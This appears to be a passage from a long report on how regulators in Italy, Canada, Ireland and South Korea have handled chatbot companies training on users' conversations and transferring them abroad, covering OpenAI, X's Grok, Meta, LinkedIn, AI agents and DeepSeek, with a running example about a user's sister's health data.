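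Volunteers can provide real conversations in large numbers. Researchers collected a million for the WildChat dataset, published in 2024, by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats. But volunteers are not typical users, and even paid ones would not reproduce the state of mind of someone frightened at two in the morning, when flattery can do the most harm.

A model can also do the rating. In a 2023 experiment by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with human experts about which of two replies was better in 85% of cases, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with one another in 81%. Models have improved greatly since then, but their reliability still varies with the task. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to check its filter's results. Human reviewers checked 100 details that the filter had marked but the dataset had not, and they agreed with the model on all of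 them. On details that the filter had missed, agreement was only 85%, and OpenAI did not use the model's judgements on those to correct its figures. A rating model may also share the chatbot's bias towards flattery if it learned from the same users.

If a model rates the chats, no stranger reads about Anna's sister, though the company must still follow the rules on legal bases and health data. A company could let a model rate most chats, use synthetic prompts for known faults, and ask users for permission before a person reads the conversations that are hard for the model to rate. This would be slower than Project Lily and would miss some faults in the chats of people who refuse. But so few chats reach a reviewer that OpenAI could probably fill its reviewers' queue with conversations from people who had agreed.

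## Two investigations of ChatGPT: Italy's annulled fine and Canada's findings

OpenAI's human reviewers read chats from people who have not opted out of training. In the spring of 2023, regulators in Italy and Canada began examining whether OpenAI may legally train on those chats. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 without deciding whether the training was lawful. Canada's regulators decided that question under Canadian law in May 2026. They imposed no fine, and OpenAI promised to change some of its practices.

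### The ban, the conditions and the fine

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations (PPC Land, 2026). Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order temporarily banning OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI then suspended ChatGPT there.

On 11 April the Garante agreed to lift the ban if OpenAI met certain conditions. The company had to explain how it used people's data for training, give users and non-users a way to object, and introduce age checks. It had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training and rely on consent or legitimate interest instead. It also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May. ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of April. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*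 (2026) credits the ban with three changes OpenAI made within weeks: a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check.

The Garante kept investigating. It opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024 and issued its decision on 2 November. The judgment of the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), the court that later heard OpenAI's challenge, lists the breaches that the Garante found:

- OpenAI had not notified the Garante of the data breach of March 2023.
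- It had not proved that it had identified a legal basis for training its models before it began processing personal data.
- Its privacy policy told people too little.
- It had no system for checking users' ages.
- It had not run the information campaign that the Garante ordered in April 2023.

In its finding on training, the Garante did not rule out that such training could have a legal basis. Under the GDPR, a company must have a basis before it starts and must be able to prove it. A company that settles on legitimate interest only after a regulator asks has therefore already broken the rule, though it may still be able to justify its later training on that basis.

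Besides the fine, the Garante ordered a six-month national campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online, to teach people how to object to the use of their data for training. The campaign might have persuaded many Italians to opt out, which could have affected OpenAI more than the €15 million fine. Investors valued the company at $300 billion by March 2025, so it could easily afford the fine.

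### How the one-stop-shop works

Each supervisory authority normally enforces the GDPR in its own country, so a company that serves all of Europe could face 30 investigations, one in each country of the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. To avoid this, the GDPR has a "one-stop-shop" for cross-border processing. The authority in the country where the company has its main or only European establishment leads the investigation and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the EDPB settles the dispute, as it did when it overruled the Irish draft decision on WhatsApp.

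A company with no establishment in the EEA cannot use the one-stop-shop and has to deal with every national authority. OpenAI was in that position when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It founded an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the data breach, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission did not formally recognise the subsidiary as OpenAI's European establishment until 15 February 2024. That was 20 days after the Garante opened its formal proceedings.

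The Garante responded by splitting the case. It sent Ireland the files on breaches it considered ongoing, kept the files on breaches it considered complete before 15 February 2024, and then fined OpenAI for the completed breaches.

### Why the Rome court annulled the decision

OpenAI gave the court ten grounds for annulment. The first was that the Garante had lost its power to decide the case, and on 18 March 2026 the court agreed.

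The GDPR has no rule for when a company acquires a European establishment in the middle of an investigation, so the court turned to Opinion 8/2019, which the EDPB had adopted at the request of the French and Swedish authorities. The opinion is not binding legislation, but the court treated it as an authoritative guide to interpretation. Under the opinion, a company that creates its main or only establishment in the EEA while a case is pending can use the one-stop-shop, and the authority handling the case must transfer it to the new lead authority. The competent authority can change until there is a final decision.

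The Garante lawfully opened its proceedings in January 2024 but had not reached a final decision when Ireland recognised the subsidiary in February. It should therefore have transferred the whole case then, nearly nine months before it imposed the fine.

The Garante answered that the opinion covers only continuing breaches, citing a paragraph in which the EDPB wrote that the question arises "mainly" with such breaches. The court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". A company's circumstances are more likely to change during a long breach, but they can also change after a breach has ended, while the investigation continues.

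The court also saw practical problems with splitting cases. Lawyers often disagree about whether a breach is complete, so a court would have to examine the merits before it knew which authority could act. Several authorities could end up with pieces of the same case, as had just happened.

Finally, the Garante argued that the law in force at the time of a breach should govern it. The court accepted the principle but found it irrelevant, because only the facts had changed, not the law. It added that other European authorities had sent their own files on OpenAI to Ireland.

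The court annulled the entire decision, including the media campaign requirement, and released the €15 million guarantee that OpenAI had provided in 2025 to have the fine suspended. It did not examine the other nine grounds, including one on the legal basis for training, so it did not rule on whether OpenAI's use of its users' data was lawful.

### Can Ireland punish what happened before 2024?

In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga argue that the court explained how the Garante lost its power over the completed breaches but not how Ireland gained it. If Ireland has no power over conduct that ended before the Irish establishment existed, no authority can punish that conduct. A company facing a dozen national investigations could then open a European office shortly before the first fine and escape all of them.

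The GDPR's wording gives this argument some support. The regulation defines cross-border processing in terms of the activities of an establishment in the EU, and OpenAI had no recognised establishment there when it launched ChatGPT. A 2024 report by an EDPB taskforce on ChatGPT also fits the Garante's approach. Cross-Border Data Forum points to a footnote in which the taskforce wrote that authorities should transfer pending cases about continuing breaches, which suggests that cases about completed breaches might be treated differently.

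On the other hand, Opinion 8/2019 provides for the new lead authority to continue the transferred case, which makes little sense if that authority cannot act on earlier conduct. The court probably read the opinion correctly. But an EDPB opinion cannot give the Irish authority a power it lacks under the GDPR, so only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether that authority can act on earlier conduct.

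The gap matters less for training on chats than for the unreported data breach, because OpenAI still trains on users' conversations and Ireland's regulator can examine what the company does now. But regulators may have lost the chance to punish OpenAI for its early conduct.

The day after the ruling, the Garante had not seen the court's reasons and could not say whether it would appeal, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. The reasons became public on 28 May 2026. It is unconfirmed whether the Garante has appealed since then, or whether Ireland has acted on the files it received. By March 2026 no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, although authorities in France, Spain, Poland and several German states had opened investigations.

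### The EDPB taskforce and the fine on Replika

The EDPB set up its taskforce in April 2023 to help national authorities coordinate their work on ChatGPT. The taskforce's May 2024 report is the closest European regulators have come to a joint view of OpenAI's training on prompts. OpenAI relied on legitimate interest to train on users' prompts, uploaded files and feedback. The taskforce did not decide whether this met the legal test, but it said OpenAI must clearly tell users that it may train on this content and be able to prove that it has told them. How well OpenAI informs users also counts when a regulator weighs the company's interest against theirs.

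The taskforce also said that OpenAI could not use its terms to make users responsible for the personal data they type. A company that offers a chatbot to the public has to expect people to enter such data, and it remains responsible for what happens to it. That is sensible, since asking a chatbot about a rash, for example, usually means revealing health information. These views were preliminary because the national investigations were still going on.

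In April 2025 the Garante also fined Luka, the American developer of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. It had blocked the app in Italy in February 2023, and found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for its data processing by that date. It also found that Luka had an inadequate privacy policy and did not check users' ages, although the company claimed to exclude minors. The Garante opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained the model behind Replika.

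The Rome judgment does not annul Luka's fine, and OpenAI's argument would help Luka only if Luka had acquired a European establishment before the Garante's decision. Whether Luka has paid the fine or challenged it on other grounds is unconfirmed, as is the outcome of the investigation into training.

### Canada's investigation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Canada's federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation of OpenAI in April 2023 after a complaint. A month later, the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, which enforce their own privacy laws, joined the investigation. The four regulators published their findings on 6 May 2026 in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The findings concern GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models ChatGPT used when the investigation began.

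The regulators interviewed OpenAI's employees, studied its written answers and tested ChatGPT themselves between November 2023 and May 2024. OpenAI refused to let them examine its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons. Much of what they know about ChatGPT's training and safeguards therefore comes from OpenAI.

Canadian law applies different tests from the GDPR. A company's purpose must be one a reasonable person would consider appropriate, and the company may not collect more personal information than that purpose justifies. It also generally needs consent. The federal law has no equivalent of legitimate interest, but it recognises implied consent, which a company can infer from the circumstances without asking. The regulators usually require express consent if the information is sensitive, if people would not reasonably expect the use, or if the use leaves a meaningful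 risk of significant harm.

### Users' chats: an appropriate purpose, but no valid consent

All four regulators accepted that OpenAI had an appropriate reason to train on users' conversations. Real chats helped it make ChatGPT's answers more relevant and safer. OpenAI used only a small subset of these chats, separated them from users' accounts, and ran them through another company's filter, which removed certain identifiers. It also told its human reviewers to leave out anything that might be personal information. The regulators concluded that the benefits were proportionate to the remaining risk.

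The regulators were much more critical of the text that OpenAI had scraped from public websites. This text made up more than 99% of the data for pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). OpenAI had not excluded social media, discussion forums or websites aimed at children, and the regulators found the collection too broad. They also rejected the argument that people had given OpenAI implied consent if, years earlier, they had posted on a forum or appeared in somebody else's post.

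OpenAI claimed implied consent for the chats too. It argued that users had typed them voluntarily after seeing a notice that people might review their chats and that OpenAI might use them for training. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia regulators held that OpenAI should have obtained express consent. Some chats contained sensitive information that the filter did not remove, such as health conditions and sexual orientation. When ChatGPT was new, many users also did not know that companies trained models on conversations, or what that involved.

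A single notice could not make up for this. Account holders saw it once, when they signed up. People who used the free website without an account saw it only after sending their first message and receiving a reply. Without an account, Anna could have described her joint pain and her sister's lupus before she saw the advice not to share anything sensitive.

The regulators also examined the opt-out. By October 2023 only a "negligible number" of Canadian users had opted out, out of several million. OpenAI might take this as a sign that people did not mind. The regulators gave three reasons to doubt that:

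- People who did not know about the training had no reason to look for a way to stop it.
- Until April 2024, users who switched training off in their settings also lost their chat history. They could avoid this by sending OpenAI a separate request.
- The opt-out was for a time missing from the settings of ChatGPT's mobile website for people who had not signed in. OpenAI fixed this on 4 November 2025.

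The figure fits King and colleagues' expectation that most people leave the training setting alone. But it cannot show how many would still have left it alone if they had known about it and had not risked losing their history.

### Why the four regulators reached different conclusions

The regulators largely agreed on what OpenAI had done wrong with the old models but disagreed on whether its newer safeguards had solved the problem, mainly because their laws differ.

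| Regulator | Training on users' chats | Training on scraped text |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | No valid consent for the old models. OpenAI may now rely on implied consent. | Too broad and without valid consent. Resolved if OpenAI keeps its promises. |
| Alberta and British Columbia | No valid consent for the old models. No finding on the newer safeguards. | Unresolved, because OpenAI cannot obtain the consent that their laws require. |
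| Quebec | Notice adequate for account holders and app users, but not for the free website. Training must be off by default. Unresolved. | OpenAI could not show that people had been properly informed or, where necessary, had consented. Unresolved. |

The federal commissioner gave two main reasons for accepting implied consent to future training on chats. The first was that the public now knows more about AI, so users may reasonably expect OpenAI to train on some of their conversations. The second was that OpenAI has developed a new filter for personal details. In the company's tests, the filter found 98–99% of the personal details in a public set of synthetic texts after fine-tuning on a small part of that set. It also found 25% more identifiers than the old filter.

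The argument from public awareness is uncomfortable because it means a company can begin a practice without valid consent and later rely on implied consent because people have got used to it. The commissioner's position is still defensible, since people's reasonable expectations do change and the law has to apply to today's users.

The filter is also weaker support than the test results suggest. The regulators could not examine it in OpenAI's systems, and the tests used synthetic texts. Before fine-tuning, OpenAI's publicly released Privacy Filter did much worse on medical and legal texts than on a general benchmark. Both filters mask identifiers, which does not help when the remaining details are enough to identify someone.

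Quebec's regulator instead examined ChatGPT's default settings. Since 22 September 2023, the province's law has required technological services with privacy settings to start with the most private ones. ChatGPT had a setting for training on chats, which OpenAI had switched on. OpenAI argued that "privacy settings" concern who can see information, not what a company does with it internally. It added that users had made an active choice by clicking "continue" and accepting its terms.

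The regulator rejected both arguments. People who choose a private setting expect it to limit how the company uses their data, as well as who sees it. The law entitles users to a choice about training, and clicking "continue" only let them choose whether to use ChatGPT. The regulator recommended that OpenAI train only on the chats of users who turn on the setting that allows it.

Article 25(2) of the GDPR also requires data protection by default, but its rule is weaker than Quebec's. It limits a company's default processing to the data that each of its purposes requires. A chatbot company can argue that training is one of its purposes and that it needs the chats for it. That argument does not help in Quebec, where the default must be the most private of the available settings.

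### How long OpenAI keeps chats, and what users can see or delete

OpenAI released GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without a finished policy on how long to keep personal information. It told the regulators that, with some exceptions, it deleted conversations within 30 days after a user closed an account or turned off chat history. But it filtered the conversations it used for training, separated them from the user's account, and kept them for up to three years, so the training copies could outlast the account.

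During the investigation, OpenAI adopted a formal policy of locking away training data it no longer needs and keeping them only to check past research. The federal commissioner accepted this for future data that OpenAI collects lawfully, provided that the company restricts access and regularly reviews whether it still needs to keep the data. Quebec's regulator did not accept the policy, and wants OpenAI either to tell users specifically about this further storage or to destroy or anonymise the data once they have served their original purpose.

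Users had trouble finding out what OpenAI held about them. ChatGPT's export tool sent them a link that expired after 24 hours and led to files that even the regulators could not fully understand. One file was called "model_comparisons.json", and Anna could hardly tell from that name whether it contained her choice between Reply A and Reply B. The export also did not show whether OpenAI had passed her information to anyone else.

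It was even harder to access information in the training data. OpenAI gave people access only if it could verify that the information was uniquely theirs, for example through an email address or a telephone number. Otherwise it told them only whether their name appeared. If Anna's sister Marie made such a request, she might learn that the words "Marie Claes" occur in the data, but not whether they refer to her or what the text says.

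Canadian privacy laws contain no general right to deletion like the GDPR's, but people can withdraw their consent, and a company must not keep information longer than it needs. OpenAI said it could not remove one person's information from a finished model. Instead, it blocked verified details from ChatGPT's answers and left them out of future training. The regulators found this inadequate for the old models because OpenAI often could not verify whose details they were. The federal commissioner accepted the same approach for current models because the new filter should leave fewer personal details in them.

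### What OpenAI promised

The regulators had asked for more than they got. They wanted a permanent, conspicuous notice in ChatGPT about the consequences of sharing sensitive information. They also wanted OpenAI to stop collecting training data from sources that contain a lot of personal information, such as social media. And they wanted it to make its models "untrain" information it had collected without consent, or show why this was impossible.

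OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but made several commitments:

- It would publish a blog post for Canadians, timed to coincide with the report, explaining that it may review chats and train on them.
- By early August 2026, people using ChatGPT's website without an account would see a notice about training before they sent their first message. OpenAI would also publish a clearer explanation of where its training data come from.
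- By early November 2026, it would make exported data easier to read and tell users how to challenge what they received. It would also report on its controls over old training data.
- By the same date, it would test a safeguard to stop ChatGPT from revealing the names and birth dates of public figures' children and other young relatives.
- It would send the regulators evidence of its progress every quarter until it had met all these commitments.

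Both deadlines had passed by December 2026. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI met them.

The notice on the website fixes a clear fault, because people will see the warning before they type. Otherwise, the commitments change little about training on chats. OpenAI did not agree to a permanent notice, or to switch training off by default as Quebec's regulator had recommended.

OpenAI had made the larger changes during the investigation. It introduced the new filter, let users keep their history when they opted out of training, and retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025. OpenAI says it did not build its current models on either one. The regulators may deserve credit for some of these changes, but the company had commercial reasons to replace old models anyway.

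### A fine that fell and findings without a fine

Italy's most effective measure was the ban of March 2023. OpenAI risked losing a national market, and within a month it had changed what it told people and what they could refuse. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, OpenAI added a switch for training to ChatGPT's settings that April, although users could already opt out through an online form from February. The fine came a year and a half later and led only to a lawsuit. An urgent ban also avoids the problem that got the fine annulled, because the GDPR lets any authority concerned take urgent provisional measures on its own territory, even if another authority has the lead.

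The Canadian approach took three years and depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The federal commissioner can only make recommendations. The three provincial regulators can issue orders, but they joined in the recommendations instead. Quebec's regulator has left open further investigations and orders, which gives OpenAI some reason to keep its promises.

Unlike Italy's investigation, Canada's produced a detailed, reasoned public judgment on the training itself that still stands. It does not bind European regulators, and parts of it would not apply in Europe. For instance, the GDPR does not recognize implied consent, so OpenAI would have to rely on legitimate interest there instead.

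The Canadian regulators' factual findings would be easier to apply in Ireland than their legal conclusions. They found that some users saw a notice too late, that people who opted out lost their chat history, and that a filter left sensitive details in the training data. If Ireland examines OpenAI's early training on chats, each of these findings would count against the company when the regulator weighs OpenAI's interests against those of its users.

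## Commitments instead of fines: the Irish regulator, Grok, Meta AI and AI agents

The Rome court read the GDPR as giving Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) authority over OpenAI's case. The DPC is also the lead authority for Google, Meta, LinkedIn and X, which have their European headquarters in Ireland. It has dealt with training on user data mainly by negotiation. A company describes what it plans to do, the DPC lists its objections, and the company changes the plan or drops it. None of the four large inquiries the DPC completed in 2025 concerned AI training, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

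### How the DPC negotiates

The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a September report on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, calls this a "voluntary, engagement-driven model". Through this model, which is separate from formal inquiries, the DPC aims to influence a product before the company starts processing personal data. Over those five years the DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services from companies including Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and X, according to the summary released with the report (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Most of these engagements ended in recommendations.

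AI accounted for one in four of the DPC's engagements with companies in 2025, up from one in 35 in 2021, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *GDPR remains 'fundamental' to AI regulation* (2026). Calling these engagements "voluntary" is generous, since few companies would refuse to talk to a regulator that can fine them 4% of their turnover. The DPC started 57% of its 498 engagements with multinational technology companies in 2025, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*.

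Transparency was the most common problem, coming up in 72% of the supervision team's decisions, as Woollacott reported in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (2026). The DPC holds that a company must inform people before it processes their data, and that explaining later doesn't make up for failing to do so. It also warns companies against notices that are hard to find or that belong to features people don't use.

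The other main concern was legitimate interest. The DPC does not rule it out as a legal basis for training, but it can check whether a company has correctly weighed its interest against people's rights (Newman, *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis*, 2026).

The DPC's dealings with LinkedIn show what it asks for in practice. In March 2025 the company told the DPC that it planned to train its own generative models on European members' data from early November. The DPC raised concerns about transparency, the amount of data, special category data and users under 18. LinkedIn then explained the training and the opt-out more clearly, narrowed the range of data it planned to use, shortened the period the data would come from, and did more to keep out minors' data. It also added filters for pages and groups where people share sensitive information, such as trade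 union content. LinkedIn had to report on how well these safeguards worked within five months of starting the training.

The DPC saw no need for further action at that point but stressed that it had not "approved or found compliant" LinkedIn's training. That wording leaves it free to act later, and LinkedIn members still have no answer on whether the training is lawful.

### X's posts and the High Court

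In July 2024, users of X, formerly Twitter, noticed a setting, already switched on, that let the company train its chatbot Grok on their posts and their conversations with it. X had been training Grok on Europeans' public posts since 7 May but did not offer an opt-out until 16 July, and at first only some users had access to it.

In early August the DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order, using a power it had never used before as a lead authority. On 8 August X undertook to stop using the public posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August to train Grok. On 4 September X agreed to make this permanent, and the court struck out the case.

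Breaking an undertaking to a court can be contempt of court. The lawyers Kelly and O'Shea took the case as a sign that the DPC was willing to escalate. But the court never decided whether X had broken the GDPR, and X paid no fine. As the DPC announced it, the undertaking covered less than three months of public posts. In its announcement, the DPC did not mention conversations with Grok or say what X should do with a model already trained on the posts.

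The privacy organisation noyb filed complaints against X in eight countries and asked their authorities to use an urgency procedure, according to Belga News Agency's *Data protection body files complaint against X over AI chatbot training*. Noyb said more than 60 million users were affected. Its founder, Max Schrems, said the DPC had acted "around the edges, not at the core of the problem", because it had not questioned whether the training was legal at all. He proposed a yes/no prompt before a company uses anyone's data.

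The DPC took up the larger question afterwards. In September 2024 it asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models, which became Opinion 28/2024, and in April 2025 it opened a formal inquiry into X's use of Europeans' data to train generative AI. That inquiry could produce the legal ruling that the court case did not, but its outcome is unconfirmed.

### Meta's pause and the Cologne ruling

Meta told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) in March 2024 that it planned to train its language model on public content that adults in Europe had shared on Facebook and Instagram. The DPC objected to parts of the plan, and Meta paused it in June, according to the *DPC statement on Meta AI*. Meta started training on 27 May 2025.

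By then it had notified all users again, given them more time to respond, and improved its objection form, which worked inside the apps and in every European country. It had told users how to make all their published posts private, which would keep those posts out of training. It had also updated its methods for removing identifying details and for filtering the training data and the model's output. These changes resemble the safeguards in Opinion 28/2024, which include a delay between collecting data and training on it, and an opt-out that requires no reason, according to Mondaq's *EDPB Opinion on AI Models and Data Protection Compliance*.

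Meta's 2025 plan also covered what people typed to its assistant, Meta AI, but not their private messages to friends and family. The public dispute was mostly about posts, and some of the safeguards work only for posts. For example, a user can make an old holiday photo private, but she can't do the same with a question about a rash that she has already asked Meta AI, so she has to use the objection form.

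A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop the training. On 23 May 2025, four days before the start date, the court refused. It held that Meta had a legitimate interest in training its model and no less intrusive alternative that would be equally effective. In the balancing test, it gave weight to the fact that the posts were public, so search engines could already find them, and that users could object or make their posts private.

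Article 9's ban on processing sensitive data was a harder problem for the court, because posts reveal illnesses, religious beliefs and political opinions. Users had arguably made their own sensitive data public, which is one of the exceptions, but they could not do that for other people who appeared in their posts. For those people, the court drew on the EU Court of Justice's case law on search engines and held that the ban takes effect only when they ask the company to remove the data.

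This is the weakest part of the ruling. Someone can ask a search engine to remove an embarrassing result because she can find it by searching for her own name. She cannot search Meta's training data this way, so she will rarely know whether it contains anything she would want removed.

The court decided the case in urgent proceedings after only a summary examination, so another court could reach a different conclusion after a full hearing. Its reasoning relied heavily on the posts being public, so it gives providers little support for training on private chats.

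The Cologne court also noted that its assessment matched that of the Irish regulator, the DPC, which had decided not to intervene. That decision therefore carried some weight in court, although the DPC had published no legal reasoning that the consumer organisation could challenge. The DPC insists that it has not approved Meta's training.

The DPC's follow-up has also been loose. In May 2025 it expected Meta to report on its safeguards that October, according to LexisNexis' *Irish DPC secures GDPR safeguards for Meta's EU/EEA LLM training* (2025). In its later annual report, the DPC said Meta's report was due once the company had completed a training run with European data.

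### Agents that read private messages

An AI agent carries out tasks in several steps, such as comparing flights or answering email. The DPC reviewed one of these, ChatGPT Agent, before OpenAI launched it in the EU in July 2025. OpenAI demonstrated the system and its safeguards, then made changes, mainly to what it told users, such as adding a reminder to monitor the agent. By late 2026 the DPC was also worried about what companies would do with the material their agents had read.

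Suppose Anna connects her mailbox to an agent and asks when her sister Marie's next hospital appointment is. The agent searches for Marie's name, opens twelve emails and copies their text into the model's input to find the date. The log contains Anna's question, the twelve emails and the answer. Engineers would like to keep the whole sequence because a model can learn from it which emails to open and when to stop looking, but if the company trains on that log, it also trains on Marie's emails.

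Several companies had planned to train on private-message data accessed by their agents or similar tools. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), dated 4 December, reports that they have given "clear commitments" not to do so. The DPC considers such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" that does not comply with the GDPR. This position is much firmer than the one it took on LinkedIn and Meta, whose training it neither approved nor condemned.

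The DPC's position on special category data is less absolute. It says companies may not train on this data "unless in full compliance with the GDPR", which the law already requires. Several companies have promised not to train on such data, but the talks are continuing.

The DPC does not name the companies, so Anna cannot tell whether the provider of her agent has promised anything. It also does not cite the GDPR articles that the training would breach, or say whether consent could make the training lawful. Consent would hardly be practical anyway, because the company would need it from everyone who had written to Anna.

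It is also unclear what counts as a private communication. Email includes both a shop's newsletter and a letter from a sister. Calendar entries and shared documents are not messages, but agents read them too, and they can be just as personal.

A company that records retrieved emails separately from what the user types can remove them from the log fairly easily. Removing email data from the agent's replies is harder. If the agent replies that Marie sees the rheumatologist on the 14th, the reply still contains health data from her email. The DPC describes the abandoned plans as using data "extracted" from message services through interactions with an agent, which would naturally include such a reply.

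Ratings, which the DPC does not mention, could create another gap. If a thumbs-up overrode the training setting for agents, as it does for chats on ChatGPT and Claude, Anna could release her sister Marie's emails for training by giving the agent a thumbs-up for finding the appointment. That would largely defeat a promise to protect Marie.

### Marie's emails and Marie's diagnosis

When Anna types a question to a chatbot, she chooses what to tell the company. The company can inform her about training before she starts, and she can switch it off. Marie's emails are meant for her sister. She may never have heard of the agent, and Anna's training settings do not reflect Marie's wishes.

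The amount of data also differs. Anna may mention three or four people in a long chat, but by connecting her mailbox she might expose ten years of messages from 500 people at once. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects people's communications, which is a good reason to treat a private letter more strictly than a public post.

But Marie is just as unaware when Anna tells a chatbot about Marie's lupus. Whether the DPC's reasoning extends to such chats depends partly on how the information reaches the chatbot.

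| How the information reaches the company | Who wrote it | How much the company receives | Do the December commitments apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent opens Marie's emails | Marie | Everything in the emails, relevant or not | Yes |
| Anna pastes one of the emails into a chat | Marie | One email that Anna picked | Unclear |
| Anna writes that her sister has lupus | Anna | One fact, in Anna's words | Probably not |

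There is a strong case for treating the pasted email like the one the agent opened. Marie wrote the same words for the same reader, and the only difference is whether Anna or a program copied them. Scatter Lab got its KakaoTalk messages from users who submitted them, and that did nothing to protect the other people in those conversations.

Pasted text is hard to filter out because it has no label showing where it came from. A company could train a classifier to look for greetings, signatures and timestamps, and leave out anything that looks like a message from someone else. The classifier would miss some messages, particularly short ones. When it was unsure, the chatbot could ask Anna whether she had written the text herself.

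A passing mention of another person is different, because people can hardly describe their own lives without talking about others. If every such mention ruled out training, few useful chats would remain. The DPC evidently does not take that position, since in the same statement it reminds people of their right to opt out of training. If Anna writes that her sister Marie is coming on Friday and the company removes the names, the risk to Marie is tiny, and legitimate interest could cover the training.

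Marie's lupus is health data, so the company needs an Article 9 exception however it learns of the diagnosis. The Cologne court's approach would let the company wait until Marie asked it to remove the information, but that ruling concerned public posts. Marie is even less likely to discover what her sister typed in a private chat than what someone posted publicly.

### No precedent and few collected fines

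Noyb and other critics object that the DPC's negotiations leave no precedent. In a formal decision, a regulator sets out the facts and which rules the company broke. The company can appeal, and other companies can see what to avoid. Authorities in other countries can also object to a draft decision, as they did in the WhatsApp case. The DPC consults these authorities during negotiations, but there is no draft decision for them to object to.

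The other complaint is that most fines go uncollected. The DPC has imposed €4.04 billion since May 2018, but the Irish state has collected only a small part of that. A court must confirm a fine before the company has to pay, and large companies usually appeal. Almost all of the 2025 total came from a single fine of €530 million on TikTok over transfers of data to China. That is about 18 times the DPC's budget for the year, so TikTok had a strong reason to spend heavily on lawyers.

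The billions in uncollected fines show that the DPC is slow to make companies pay, but they also weaken the critics' case, because they show that fines are a slow way to change what companies do. Italy's Garante took 19 months to fine OpenAI over ChatGPT, and a court annulled the fine 16 months later. The DPC obtained its December commitments after talks that it says took place "in recent weeks".

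Inside Privacy's *Irish Data Protection Commission Publishes 2021 Annual Report* (2022) noted that the DPC has long rejected the idea that the size of a regulator's fines shows how effective it is. The DPC mainly argues that early engagement prevents breaches. Prevention matters especially for training, because a fine does not remove anyone's data from a finished model.

The record only partly supports that argument. The December commitments are the best example, provided that none of the companies had already begun. Google also delayed and changed its Gemini chatbot after consulting the DPC, according to Echo Live's *Tech giants working closely on AI compliance, says Data Protection Commission*. Meta gave people better notices and an easier way to object, but it went ahead with the training. With X, the DPC acted only after the company had been using people's posts for three months.

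It is also hard to know what the companies would have done without the DPC. Some might have dropped their plans anyway after a public outcry. Some may also have asked for more than they needed because they expected to give something up. The public mostly has to rely on the DPC's own account of what it achieved.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office also negotiated changes to data practices with ten AI developers, as Stan reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (2026).

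EU competition law lets the European Commission accept such promises from a company, publish them and make them legally binding. If the company breaks them, the Commission can fine it without first proving that the original conduct was illegal. The GDPR has no such procedure, but the DPC could still publish the December commitments with the companies' names, the exact wording and a date for checking them. Anna would then know whether her agent's provider had promised to leave Marie's emails alone, and noyb could complain if the provider broke that promise.

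## Sending chats abroad: DeepSeek and transfers to China and the United States

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose free chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025. It had no office in the EU, so it had no lead authority, and Ireland's regulator could not negotiate with it on behalf of the other EU regulators. Authorities in Italy and Berlin acted separately and relied on different articles of the GDPR. South Korea's regulator investigated the chatbot under Korean law.

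### Three regulators and one chatbot

On 28 January 2025, Italy's Garante asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China, according to the Garante's *IA*. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had no plans to do so, and had removed its app from the Italian app stores. It also claimed that the GDPR did not apply to it.

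The Garante found that the app was no longer in the app stores, but the website still worked and people with accounts could still log in. It concluded in its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) that DeepSeek was therefore offering a service to people in Italy, which is enough to bring a foreign company under the GDPR. The company had no representative in the EU, and its privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of data. The Garante treated storing data in China as a breach of Article 32, which covers security. It ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy and opened a full investigation.

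In April 2025 South Korea's PIPC, which had fined Scatter Lab over Iruda, found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without proper consent, according to MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers* (2025). DeepSeek had sent the text of users' prompts to one of these companies, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

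DeepSeek answered that Volcano Engine was legally separate from ByteDance and that the transfers helped to improve the service and its security. The regulator replied that neither purpose required sending whole prompts, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). The same objection would apply to a company in California. DeepSeek stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine on 10 April, and the regulator recommended that it have the earlier ones destroyed, according to CADE's *Privacy violations*. DeepSeek also admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. New downloads, which had stopped in February, resumed at the end of April.

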